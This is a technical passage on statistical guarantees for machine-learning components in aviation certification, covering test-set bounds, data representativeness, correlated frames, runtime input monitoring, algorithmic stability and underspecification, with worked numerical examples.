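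The statistical bound worked well for ACAS Xu because each network had about a thousand training examples per weight. But ACAS Xu is also the system that least needs such a bound, because a developer can check every entry in its tables. A small gap in the loss also doesn't ensure correct advice. According to EASA's report, the scores of two manoeuvres may differ by only 1%, so an error of a fraction of a percent in each score can change which manoeuvre the system recommends.

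The bounds were useless for the other two systems. The team estimated that tight bounds would require more than a billion training examples. The damage detector had so little data that it reached only 62% on dents and 41% on lightning strikes, according to EASA's slides, and this low performance was a bigger problem than the lack of a bound.

The team dismissed bounds from held-out data too quickly. It noted that, under the standard formula for a test set, a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence would take 265 million images, and turned to bounds from the literature instead. A footnote puts the requirement for one percentage point at 90% confidence at almost 50,000 images, but the formula gives about 15,000. If there are no misses in the test, the exact limit shows that 30,000 images are enough to establish an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

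It also rejected Kawaguchi's bound for held-out data as vacuous, arguing that the set of possible models is infinite. However, the set only has to be independent of the held-out images. It may depend on the training data, so it can consist of the twenty detectors the company has trained, or a single finished one.

The project ultimately recommends relying on what EASA's report calls "a bundle of clues" rather than on a bound. These clues include statistical tests, simulations of different operating conditions, learning curves, several performance measures chosen with experts in the application, and an analysis of the remaining errors. The project also suggests conformal prediction, which attaches to each output a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

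This is reasonable engineering advice, but a bundle of clues is not the quantifiable bound that LM-04 asks for.

### Dividing one stock of images

Suppose the company has 100,000 independent labelled images and a detector with a million weights. It can train on all the images and rely on a bound calculated from the training data, or train on 90,000 and test on the other 10,000. The table compares the upper limits on operational error at 95% confidence. The first three rows assume a training error of 0.1%, and the compression and PAC-Bayes rows use the tighter formulas available for small errors.

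| Use of the images | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Train on all, VC bound | None |
| Train on all, compress the network to 10 kilobytes | 43% |
| Train on all, PAC-Bayes with a divergence of 5,144 | 5.5% |
| Train on 90,000, miss on 80 of the other 10,000 | 0.96% |

The PAC-Bayes row is optimistic, because it uses the divergence measured for a network that only had to sort handwritten digits into two groups. To give as tight a bound as the test set does, the divergence would have to be about 630 nats, which means that everything the detector learned from 100,000 photographs would have to fit in a file of about 113 bytes.

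Giving up a tenth of the training images has a much smaller effect. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, the detector trained on 90,000 has an error of 0.80%, and one trained on all 100,000 would have 0.76%. The company can't recover the difference by retraining on all the images after the test, because the guarantee covers only the weights the company tested.

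A separate test set also leaves the company free to choose its training data, because only the test images have to match the operating conditions. A bound computed from the training data requires those images to be independent draws from the operating distribution, so the company could not count altered copies or include extra pictures of snow, although both can improve a detector. In the MLEAP project's clothing experiment, adding 40,000 rotated and shifted copies to the 60,000 originals lowered the test error, but adding many more raised it again.

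Before training, the company can calculate both a training-data bound, as LM-04 expects, and Hoeffding's margin for a test set, so the bound's one apparent advantage is not unique to it. For example, the company can write into its plan that a test on 10,000 images will leave a margin of at most 1.22 percentage points.

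## Whether the data represent the flights to come

The margin of 1.22 percentage points for 10,000 test images holds only if the images are drawn independently from the operating distribution. Photographs from test flights can easily fail both conditions, because an aircraft films the same runway for minutes at a time and a test campaign flown in June includes no images of snow.

### The operational design domain

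Checking whether the data represent future flights requires a description of the operating conditions, and EASA asks for two. The operational domain (OD) sets out the conditions in which the whole system should work, such as weather and geography. The operational design domain (ODD) does the same for the machine learning constituent in more detail, listing operating parameters with a range and a distribution for each. Some parameters matter only to the model, such as the contrast of the camera image or the blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, as the height of the sun depends on the time of day.

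The ODD can be narrower than the OD. If the detector does badly in fog, the company can exclude fog from the ODD even though the aircraft may fly in it, but the rest of the system then has to identify the fog and work without the detector.

The generalisation guarantee depends on how the parameters in the ODD are distributed, but their ranges are much easier to write down. Werner and colleagues complain that EASA gives only limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing one to the other. Schweighofer and colleagues list inadequate domain definitions among the common pitfalls in their audits. In slides on its MLEAP project, EASA describes the domain of the aircraft inspection system as pictures taken under "acceptable lighting and blur conditions", indoors and outdoors, which is not specific enough to draw a random sample from.

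No list of parameters fully describes an image. EASA calls an input an outlier if it lies outside the range of a listed parameter, and a novelty if it lies inside every listed range but would be out of range on a parameter the list lacks. For example, wildfire smoke may turn the whole scene orange while every listed parameter, such as visibility and brightness, stays in range.

EASA's definition of "out of distribution" is less helpful, because it refers to data from a different distribution than the training data. If a company deliberately adds extra snow to its training images, every ordinary flight is out of distribution by this definition. A guarantee drawn from test data depends instead on whether the flights match the distribution of the test data.

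### Every condition, in the right proportions

A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed as they are in operation. Suppose one approach in 100 takes place in fog, and the company tests on 5,000 foggy images and 5,000 clear ones. The set covers fog well but isn't representative. If the detector misses on 1% of foggy images and 0.1% of clear ones, its error on the test set will be 0.55%, five times its error of 0.11% in operation.

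A random sample of 10,000 approaches is representative, but it may well contain no approach over fresh snow at dusk.

MLEAP's speech recogniser for air traffic control, which had to work with French and Chinese accents, shows how a gap in completeness can arise. The project's slides list four collections of recordings from outside Airbus, about 34 hours in total, with Czech, Slovak, German, French, Australian and American speakers. Chinese speakers appear only in Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings.

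EASA wants all three data sets to be both complete and representative, although a guarantee based on test data doesn't require the training data to be either. The company could test the model on a random sample of operations to bound its average error, and on a second set with extra images of rare conditions to check each condition separately. A single set would have to be very large to serve both purposes.

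The proportions also have to be right for combinations of conditions. Cima and colleagues recall machine learning folklore about a tank detector that relied entirely on the time of day. Tanks and times of day may each have appeared in sensible proportions, but the presence of a tank was correlated with the time of day. Similarly, half of a company's images could show wet runways and half could show dusk, with none showing both.

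### 100,000 frames from 50 approaches

Suppose the company films 50 approaches and keeps 2,000 frames from each. If the detector misses on one frame, it may well miss on the next. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some are isolated, and changing a few pixels removes them. Others occur where training data were scarce or the task is harder, and can last for many frames.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on two frames of the same approach, m the number of frames per approach, and σ² the variance of the error on one frame. The average error over n frames then has the variance

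Var = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

because each frame has m − 1 companions, and each of them adds a covariance of ρσ². The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing by it gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ) = 100,000 / (1 + 1,999 · 0.1) ≈ 498

Filming at a higher frame rate hardly helps. If images from the same approach have a correlation of 0.1, 50 approaches can never provide more information than 500 independent images, however many frames the camera takes.

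The table shows what the company could claim, at 95% confidence, if the detector missed on none of the 100,000 frames.

| What counts as one observation | Number | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Each effective image, at a correlation of 0.1 | 498 | 0.6% |
| Each approach | 50 | 5.8% |

The first limit is wrong. The second is an approximation, since the design effect corrects the variance of the number of misses but not its whole distribution. It also depends on a correlation that the company can't estimate from this test, because a test without misses can't show how misses cluster. The third requires only that the approaches be independent and equally long.

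To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 approaches without a miss if it counts approaches, but only 301 if it can justify a correlation of 0.1. At six approaches an hour, that is about 500 flight hours in the first case and 50 in the second.

Errors may also be correlated across approaches to the same airport. If the company flies 500 approaches at ten airports and this correlation is 0.1, the same formula gives the equivalent of about 85 independent approaches. Putting each approach or airport into only one of the three data sets prevents leaks between the sets, but it doesn't make the images within the test set independent of each other.

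### When the fog comes in

Suppose the detector misses on half of all foggy frames. Fog then adds 0.05 percentage points to the operational error if 0.1% of frames are foggy, and 5 points if 10% are. A detector with an operational error of 0.2% in the first case would have an error of about 5.1% in the second, although neither its weights nor the range of conditions has changed.

There is a general limit on how much harm such a shift can do. The total variation distance between two distributions D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set A of labelled images:

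TV(D, D′) = max over A of |D(A) − D′(A)|

For any error metric between 0 and 1,

E_D′(f) ≤ E_D(f) + TV(D, D′)

The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from images the detector always gets right to images it always gets wrong, and the average error rises by the full distance. In the fog example, the distance is 9.9 points if only the share of foggy frames changes. The average error rises by about 4.9 points, because the detector still gets half of the foggy frames right.

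Under the inequality, a distance of just a tenth of a percentage point could use up the entire allowance for a detector that may miss on only one image in 1,000. Nobody can measure the distance for whole images, also, because it covers every conceivable set of images. The inequality is useful mainly when the company has good reason to believe that only a few known conditions will change, and can count how often they occur.

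### A separate limit for each condition

The company can protect itself against a changing mix by testing each condition separately. Let q_k be the share of operations in condition k, E_k the detector's error there, and U_k an upper limit on that error from test data. Then

E_op = Σ q_k · E_k ≤ Σ q_k · U_k ≤ the largest U_k

If every limit is below 1 in 1,000, the operational error is too, whether fog makes up 0.1% of frames or 10%, so the company no longer needs to know the shares.

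The earlier calculation required about 53,000 images for ten separate conditions, but testing combinations of conditions requires far more. Five parameters with five ranges each, such as visibility, sun height, distance, runway surface and season, produce 3,125 cells. Showing that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in every cell, with 95% confidence overall, requires 11,038 images per cell without a miss, or about 34.5 million images in all.

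Rare conditions are also hard to find. If a condition occurs on one approach in 1,000, a company that waited for the 5,296 independent examples it needs would have to fly about 5.3 million approaches. It has to seek out the condition instead, and the examples it collects may not represent what later flights will encounter. For example, a crew that gets all its fog data at one coastal airport has tested the detector only in that airport's fog. The separate limits protect against changes in how often fog occurs, but not against a different kind of fog.

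A more modest method is to use a few broad conditions that engineers expect to matter. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a data set and benchmark for runway detection, divides the landing approach into three segments by distance, so that developers can see how performance changes as the runway grows larger in the image. It also tightens the cone of positions from which the camera sees the runway. The positions inside such a cone need a distribution too, because sampling them evenly gives too much weight to the edges if aircraft mostly fly near the middle.

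### Checking the data

To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells, which it calls hypercubes, and counting the data points in each. This works well for a handful of parameters. But ten parameters with five ranges each produce almost 10 million cells, and most will be empty. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes completeness with so many parameters as a significant engineering hurdle.

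An easier target is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears somewhere in the data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) associates it with EASA's objective LM-16. The paper treats pairwise coverage separately from representativeness, which it assesses first by comparing simulated data with target distributions. This separation is sensible because, for five parameters with five ranges each, 25 well-chosen images can cover every pair but give almost no information about an error rate.

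EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which projects the data onto two or three dimensions so people can look for gaps in a plot. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, which is a reasonable aim for completeness but a bad one for representativeness, because real flights cluster around common conditions.

EASA lists standard goodness-of-fit tests for checking whether data are representative in a single parameter, such as altitude or image brightness. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distribution in the data with the expected one. With 10,000 independent images and the usual 5% threshold, the test indicates a mismatch only if the two cumulative distributions differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points at some value. A real mismatch of one point can easily go undetected, and by the total variation inequality it could add a full percentage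 point to the error. The test also requires an expected distribution, and EASA identifies the lack of reliable information about these distributions as a major difficulty.

Tests on single parameters cover little of what is in an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, as Cima and colleagues note, so methods that test whole images usually compress them first. If the compressed data have the wrong distribution, so do the original images. The original images can still have the wrong distribution when the compressed data have the right one, because the compression may have removed the difference.

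A distribution discriminator, from the first EASA–Daedalean project, is a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. The estimate must be high for data from that distribution and low for other data. The discriminator is easy to test because it needs no labels, but someone has to supply data from other distributions, and success at rejecting data with snow is no evidence that it will reject data with smoke.

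A related method is to train a classifier to tell test images from operational ones. If it correctly classifies 55% of new images, half from each source, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.1. If it does no better than chance, the distributions may still differ, because the classifier may be poor.

EASA's last suggestion is to measure the similarity between data sets, such as the training and test data. Two sets drawn at random from one summer's flights will look very similar even though neither includes winter flights.

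### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP team found a notable lack of tools made for data completeness or representativeness. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, drew on over 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on simple data sets before moving to the aviation systems.

According to EASA's MLEAP report, the methods gave usable results for tables and images, but not for speech that a network had converted into lists of numbers. No method could isolate even a few of the fifteen factors. The report calls the methods' output "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis. Still, the team dismissed few methods outright and found the results encouraging overall.

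The project recommends starting from the operational design domain (ODD), which defines what data to collect, and then using the trained model to find what the data lack. These methods help a company find faults in its data, but they don't produce a number that can be used in the guarantee, and an expert still has to judge whether what remains is good enough.

### The traffic cone

Cima and colleagues describe a Daedalean aircraft-detection network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tall, roughly triangular pylon. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported the case as an example of undesirable behaviour that explainability methods can identify. These methods show which parts of an image a network responds to.

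The resemblance is a plausible explanation. A developer could test it by painting out the pylon in the helicopter pictures and seeing whether the network's confidence drops.

Checks on the ODD's parameters would probably not have found this fault, because a picture of a cone can have an ordinary brightness, contrast and time of day. Even with exactly the right proportion of helicopters, the training data could have allowed the network to treat any such triangle as part of a helicopter if they contained too few other triangular objects. Cima and colleagues recommend using explainability methods to look for evidence that a model uses its data in ways that don't fit the operational space. They also warn against confirmation bias, since anyone who studies enough of these pictures can find one that supports what they already believe.

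### Synthetic runways

Synthetic images can fill gaps in real data, and EASA accepts them as a complement to it. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open data set for runway detection that consists mostly of synthetic images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings. For the synthetic images, the generator calculates where the runway's four corners appear from the known positions of the camera and the runway, so no annotator has to mark them.

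*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes image generators based on Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, and real footage from selected YouTube channels. It compares a real image with generated ones and finds the runway surroundings very similar, although the weather differs. This similarity is encouraging for training, but one comparison by eye doesn't establish that a network will perform equally well on real and generated images. The real footage isn't a random sample of landings either, because pilots choose which ones to publish.

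A company could generate 3 million independent images and show a miss rate below one in a million, but only in the simulator. The total variation inequality doesn't help extend this result to real flights. If a program can reliably tell real images from generated ones, perhaps by their texture, the total variation distance between the two is close to 100 percentage points.

It is better to compare them in pairs. For each real image, the company generates the same view of the same runway and runs the detector on both. Then

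P(miss on real) ≤ P(miss on synthetic) + P(miss on real but not on synthetic)

The first term on the right can be tiny. Showing that the second is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent real images without such a disagreement, but the same number of real images without a miss would prove the same limit on the miss rate directly. So the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real images needed here. It is still very useful for training, for covering dangerous or rare conditions, and for finding failures before the real test.

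### Monitoring inputs in flight

The aircraft will sometimes meet conditions that even good test data don't contain. Under objective EXP-05, the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can discard the detector's output.

Suppose a share q of inputs comes from outside the tested distribution, and the monitor lets a share β of these through. If E is the detector's error on the tested distribution, then

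rate of undetected misses ≤ (1 − q) · E + q · β

If a detector's ODD excludes fog, but fog still makes up 10% of frames and the monitor lets 5% of foggy frames through, fog adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the undetected error. If the detector misses on half of the foggy frames that get through, fog adds 0.25 points, compared with 5 points without the monitor. The company can show that β is at most 5% for fog with only 59 independent foggy images, provided the monitor catches all of them.

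The limit on β applies only to the kind of fog in those 59 images. For wildfire smoke, β could be 100%. The company also can't sample conditions it hasn't thought of. Cima and colleagues ask for a careful analysis of the probability that out-of-distribution data go undetected, but no test set can measure that probability for every possible new condition.

Making the monitor stricter also causes more false alarms. If one frame in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also rejects 1% of ordinary frames, about 91% of its alarms are false, and a pilot would soon learn to ignore them.

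A monitor also doesn't make the detector better. Cima and colleagues point out that even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the system detects its failures, however frequent they are. They describe an experimental taxiing system that includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety. A taxiing aircraft can stop when something looks wrong, but one on final approach needs a pilot or another system to take over.

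In 2026, researchers working on vision-based landing looked for better signals of when not to trust a prediction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) draws on several kinds of methods, including ODD checks and nearest-neighbour methods, which measure how far an image lies from known images in the network's internal representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a further check for inputs that are "out of model scope". Developers first establish which internal features the network relies on to locate the runway. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has a high confidence score.

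This check could catch failures that checks on brightness or on the output would miss, but it would probably not have caught the traffic cone. If the network confused the cone with a rotor pylon, the features it relied on were present, but they were the wrong features to rely on. Like any other monitor, the new check also needs to be tested for how many bad inputs it lets through and how many good ones it rejects.

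If the ODD includes fog, checks on single frames cannot detect that fog has become more common, because each foggy frame is acceptable. The operator has to keep records to detect the change. EASA expects applicants to use recorded data to look for drift in the inputs, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that some developers had no such controls. A large change is easy to detect. If fog affects 10% of approaches instead of the expected 0.1%, there is a 97% chance of at least two foggy approaches among the first 50, compared with about 0.1% if the expectation was right. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take several thousand approaches to detect.

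## Whether it matters how the model was trained

If a detector misses on 80 of 10,000 independent and representative test images, its operational error is at most 0.96% at 95% confidence, regardless of how long it was trained. Cima and colleagues conclude from the general form of such bounds that the training process is "in theory irrelevant". They are right, but the claim covers less than an applicant might hope.

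### Why training drops out of the bound

A bound from training data usually covers a whole model class F:

P_S∼Dⁿ [ E_op(f) ≤ E_obs(f, S) + ε for every f in F ] ≥ 1 − δ

The argument has three premises:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every model in F at once.
2. The margin ε depends only on the class, the data and δ, as in the VC bound.
3. Training returned a model in F.

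If all three are true, the inequality holds for the returned model, however it was trained. The formula doesn't include the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training data) or the starting weights, so changing them can't make the inequality false.

The argument shows that the limit is valid, but the limit can still be high because it depends on the observed error, which training determines. If the company stops training too early, the detector may fail on 30% of its training images, and the guaranteed limit will be 30% plus the same ε.

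A bound on the error rate computed from test data also doesn't depend on the model class, because it covers only the one finished model. The bound would be equally valid for weights from a faulty training program or weights chosen at random, though it would probably be near 100%. The only fact about training that affects the bound's validity is whether the test images influenced it, and nobody can tell that from the weights. Many developers start from a network that another organisation has trained on millions of photographs from the internet. If a developer takes its test images from published landing videos, some of them may have been in that earlier training data.

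### Where training comes back in

Cima and colleagues add that the model has to come from the class that the bound covers, so a low training error is not enough. If the company planned a five-layer network and switched to eight layers after seeing the training results, the bound for five-layer networks doesn't apply.

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds require extra steps during or after training, such as shrinking the network, but the bound usually depends on the result of those steps and not on how they ran. If a fault in the compression program damages the network, the observed error of the compressed network rises, but the bound still holds.

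Cima and colleagues would also let applicants use the training process as supporting evidence. For a convex loss, which has no separate dips where training could get stuck, theory can sometimes give a limit on the error based on the number of training steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so they suggest checking qualitatively that the training and validation losses fall smoothly. EASA has applicants record the training curves under objective LM-05.

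A sudden jump in the training or validation curve is a good reason to check for a corrupted batch of images or an excessive learning rate. A smooth training curve is only weak evidence that the network will work on new images, since networks can also reach zero training error on random labels. The validation curve is more informative because it would show if the network failed on images outside the training set.

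### Algorithmic stability

The opposing view is that the guarantee should be based on the training algorithm. If training reaches only a small and well-behaved part of the model class, a bound that doesn't account for training leaves out the most useful information available.

In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed this idea as uniform stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the model's error on any input. In the version that Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) use in *Train faster, generalize better*, which allows for randomness in training, the stability ε_stab is the smallest number for which

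E_A[ ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z) ] ≤ ε_stab

for every input z and every two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A(S) is the model that algorithm A produces from S, ℓ is its loss on z, and the average is over the random choices in training. Karp (2020) gives a variant that removes an example instead of replacing it, and describes uniform stability as the strictest of the stability conditions.

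Stability limits the generalisation gap. Suppose the company replaces one training photograph with a new one and retrains. The new photograph is a training image for the retrained detector but an unseen image for the original. If the two detectors have nearly the same error on it, the original does about as well on an unseen image as the retrained one does on a training image. Averaging this comparison over all positions in the data set shows that the expected gap is at most ε_stab. The program that memorises photographs is as unstable as possible, because its error on an image goes from 1 to 0 when that image enters the training data.

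The proof doesn't involve counting models. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) emphasise in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that their related approach needs neither VC dimension nor a bound that holds for every model in the class.

### What stability says about gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one or a few random examples at a time. They imagined two training runs that make the same random choices but use data sets that differ in one image. The runs stay identical until they reach that image, and they asked how fast the weights drift apart after that.

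Their limits depend on the shape of the loss. In the table, n is the number of training images, T is the number of steps and η_t is the learning rate at step t. L is the steepest slope the loss can have, and β limits how fast the slope can change. The strongly convex case requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere by at least μ. Developers can meet this requirement for some models by penalising large weights.

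| Loss | Limit on ε_stab | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | (2L²/n) · Σ η_t | Grows with the sum of the learning rates |
| Strongly convex | 2L²/(μn) | None |
| Not convex, with η_t ≤ c/t | Roughly T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n | Grows almost in proportion to T if βc is large |

In the convex case, the runs move apart only when they use the differing image, which happens on average once in n steps. With L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the expected gap in the loss is at most 0.02 after one pass through 100,000 images and at most 0.2 after ten. Doubling the number of images wouldn't lower either limit, because each pass would then take twice as many steps.

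Without convexity, the distance between the runs can also grow on images they share, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ per step. If β = 100 and η = 0.01, the distance could double at every step. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the learning rate falls at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number. The runs will probably take many steps before they reach the differing image, and by then the steps are small.

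This assumption is very restrictive. With 100,000 images, a million steps, a loss between 0 and 1, L = 10, β = 100 and c = 0.01, the full formula limits the expected gap to about 0.028. But the learning rates then add up to only 0.14, so the maximum distance the weights can move in a million steps is about the same as in 14 steps at a constant rate of 0.01. Raising c to 1 raises the limit to about 9.3, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Common networks built from piecewise linear functions also fail the smoothness condition, because their slopes can jump.

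In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, networks trained on random labels had a gap of about 90 percentage points. The expected gap can't exceed ε_stab, so ε_stab for that training method, measured in misclassifications, is at least about 0.9. Uniform stability covers every possible data set, so the same useless figure applies when the labels are correct. Stability analysis can therefore give a good guarantee only for training that is too short or too cautious to fit random labels.

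Hardt and colleagues also note that their limits apply to the average over many training sets, not to one training set with 99% confidence. They found no reasonable stability result for ordinary gradient descent on non-convex losses, because it uses every image at every step and so reaches the differing image immediately. They offer no way to design a model that is both stable and accurate, whereas stability alone is easy to achieve, since a detector that always predicts the same corners is perfectly stable.

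In experiments, changing a single training example affected the model much less than the theory allowed. Hardt and colleagues removed or swapped single examples in several standard data sets and retrained with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. The distance between the original and retrained weights grew less than proportionally with the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap.

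Later work has removed some of the limitations:

- Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert (2018) replaced the worst case over all data sets with a version that depends on the actual distribution, which avoids the problem with random labels.
- Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák (2019) proved much tighter guarantees that hold with high confidence.
- Dominic Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) proved a weaker, average form of stability for gradient descent on sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer.
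- *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) takes up momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. Hardt and colleagues had suspected that it might make training less stable.

None of these results gives a runway detector with dozens of layers a limit close to the 0.96% from its test data. A stability guarantee also depends on the training program having run as recorded. If a software fault kept the learning rate constant when it should have fallen, the stability limit would be wrong, but the limit from the test data would still hold.

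### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

The strongest evidence that training matters comes from models that perform equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other conditions.

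D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pre-trained weights, varying only the random choices in the final stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on artificially degraded versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

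| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

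If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary images did little to predict which ResNets would do well on degraded images. On ObjectNet, the average accuracies were close, but two ResNets gave different answers for about 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

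A test with a new camera is closer to a problem that an aircraft manufacturer could face if it changed its camera supplier. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, and the smaller number of those images didn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

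These results are consistent with the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A limit calculated from ordinary test images is valid for all 50 ResNets, as long as they are used on ordinary images. The guarantee assumes that the test data come from the operating distribution, and this assumption fails in the experiments with degraded images and the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues likewise treat a held-out test as a guarantee of average performance on data from the same distribution as the test images.

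Underspecification can also cause trouble when every premise holds. If one image in 100 were pixelated, a difference of 2.4 points on those images would change overall accuracy by only 0.024 points, which no ordinary test would detect. D'Amour and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. For one of the four skin types they checked, accuracy varied between the copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence because they made four comparisons, and they call the results exploratory.

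The random seed, which no engineer chooses for a safety reason, can affect how a detector behaves in wildfire smoke or on rare kinds of runway. The company can check for this by training ten copies with different seeds and comparing them on such images. Large differences would show that the training data don't determine what the detector does in those conditions.

### Why EASA still asks about training

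Objective LM-07 requires the applicant to consider bias and variance when choosing a family of models, and to provide "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". Here, bias is the error that remains because the models are too simple, and variance is how much the trained model changes from one training set to another. EASA suggests estimating both with methods such as retraining on random resamples of the data. Reproducibility here means that similar data lead to a similar model.

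Reproducibility, the ability to repeat a training run exactly, is a different property, and EASA lists it separately under configuration management (CM-01). A company can often achieve it by recording the data, the software and the seed, and fixing the order of the calculations. But exactly repeating the run that produced one of the 50 ResNets would give the same network every time, so the company would learn nothing about the other 49.

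EASA's next objective, LM-08, requires the selected model to meet its targets for bias and variance, but defines these as the mean and variance of the "in-sample error". If that means the error on the training images, as it does in EASA's formula for the generalisation gap, a program that memorises those images has zero bias and zero variance by this measure. The variance of one model's errors across images also doesn't show how much the model would differ if it were trained again.

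LM-11 calls for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm, while LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model. The disturbances EASA lists for LM-11 include wrong labels, replaced data points (the change Bousquet and Elisseeff considered), and random starting weights (which D'Amour and colleagues varied).

An applicant with a good test result could object to both objectives. The aircraft will carry only one trained detector, and its measured error remains valid even if a second training run produces a worse one. In its September 2026 paper, EASA accepts a similar argument for aviation organisations' AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

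However, testing on 10,000 images does not fully verify a detector, and EASA's case for the two objectives is strongest for conditions that those images lack or barely include. According to the same paper, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". That is true in these conditions, although the guarantee itself does not depend on how the model was trained. If retrained copies agree in these conditions, that is some evidence that the behaviour comes from the data and not from the seed. It is far from proof that the behaviour is correct, because all the copies may have learned to mistake a traffic cone for a helicopter.

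Repeating the training exactly can also support the guarantee. If an auditor reruns the training from the recorded data and gets the same weights, the company has shown that the recorded data was enough to produce them. The rerun would expose test images that someone had secretly added to the training data, but not a design choice that an engineer made after looking at the test results.

The objectives are most useful to a company that expects to retrain, for example when it adds new airports. Stable training makes it more likely that the next detector will pass its own test, but the company still has to run that test. If ten independent runs all produce an acceptable detector, the exact upper limit on the share of runs that fail is still 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. For a detector that is already finished, the same computing time may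 be more useful for testing those weights in rare conditions.

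## What can go wrong in the learning environment

A mistake in the training program can produce a bad detector, but it can't invalidate the limit from a fair test. However, the company usually runs the test with the same software and on the same kind of machine as the training, and a fault in either can make a bad detector look good.

### From a line of code to the processor

Cima and colleagues describe the learning environment as four layers of software on top of the hardware.

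| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Turns the developer's description of the network into a series of operations, and calculates the gradients | TensorFlow, PyTorch |
| Kernel library | Supplies fast versions of common operations | cuDNN, MIOpen, oneDNN |
| Execution layer | Runs those operations on the processor's many units | CUDA, ROCm |
| Driver | Schedules jobs and moves data to and from the processor's memory | Nvidia's and AMD's drivers |
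| Processor | Does the arithmetic | Graphics processors (GPUs), or chips built for neural networks |

A developer may write one line of code to request a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. The framework passes the request to a library such as cuDNN, which can calculate the convolution in several ways and time them to find the fastest. On Nvidia's GPUs, the program then takes the form of PTX, a documented intermediate language, but proprietary software translates PTX into the instructions the chip runs.

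This makes it hard to be sure what the stack computes. The manufacturers keep the details of their chips and drivers secret, and the open parts are very large. In April 2021, Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files in TensorFlow. Many companies also rent their machines from a cloud provider and have to trust that those machines execute the expected instructions. The learning environment doesn't have to be very reliable, though, as long as someone notices the errors, because a crash during training only causes a delay.

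### Faults that only make the detector worse

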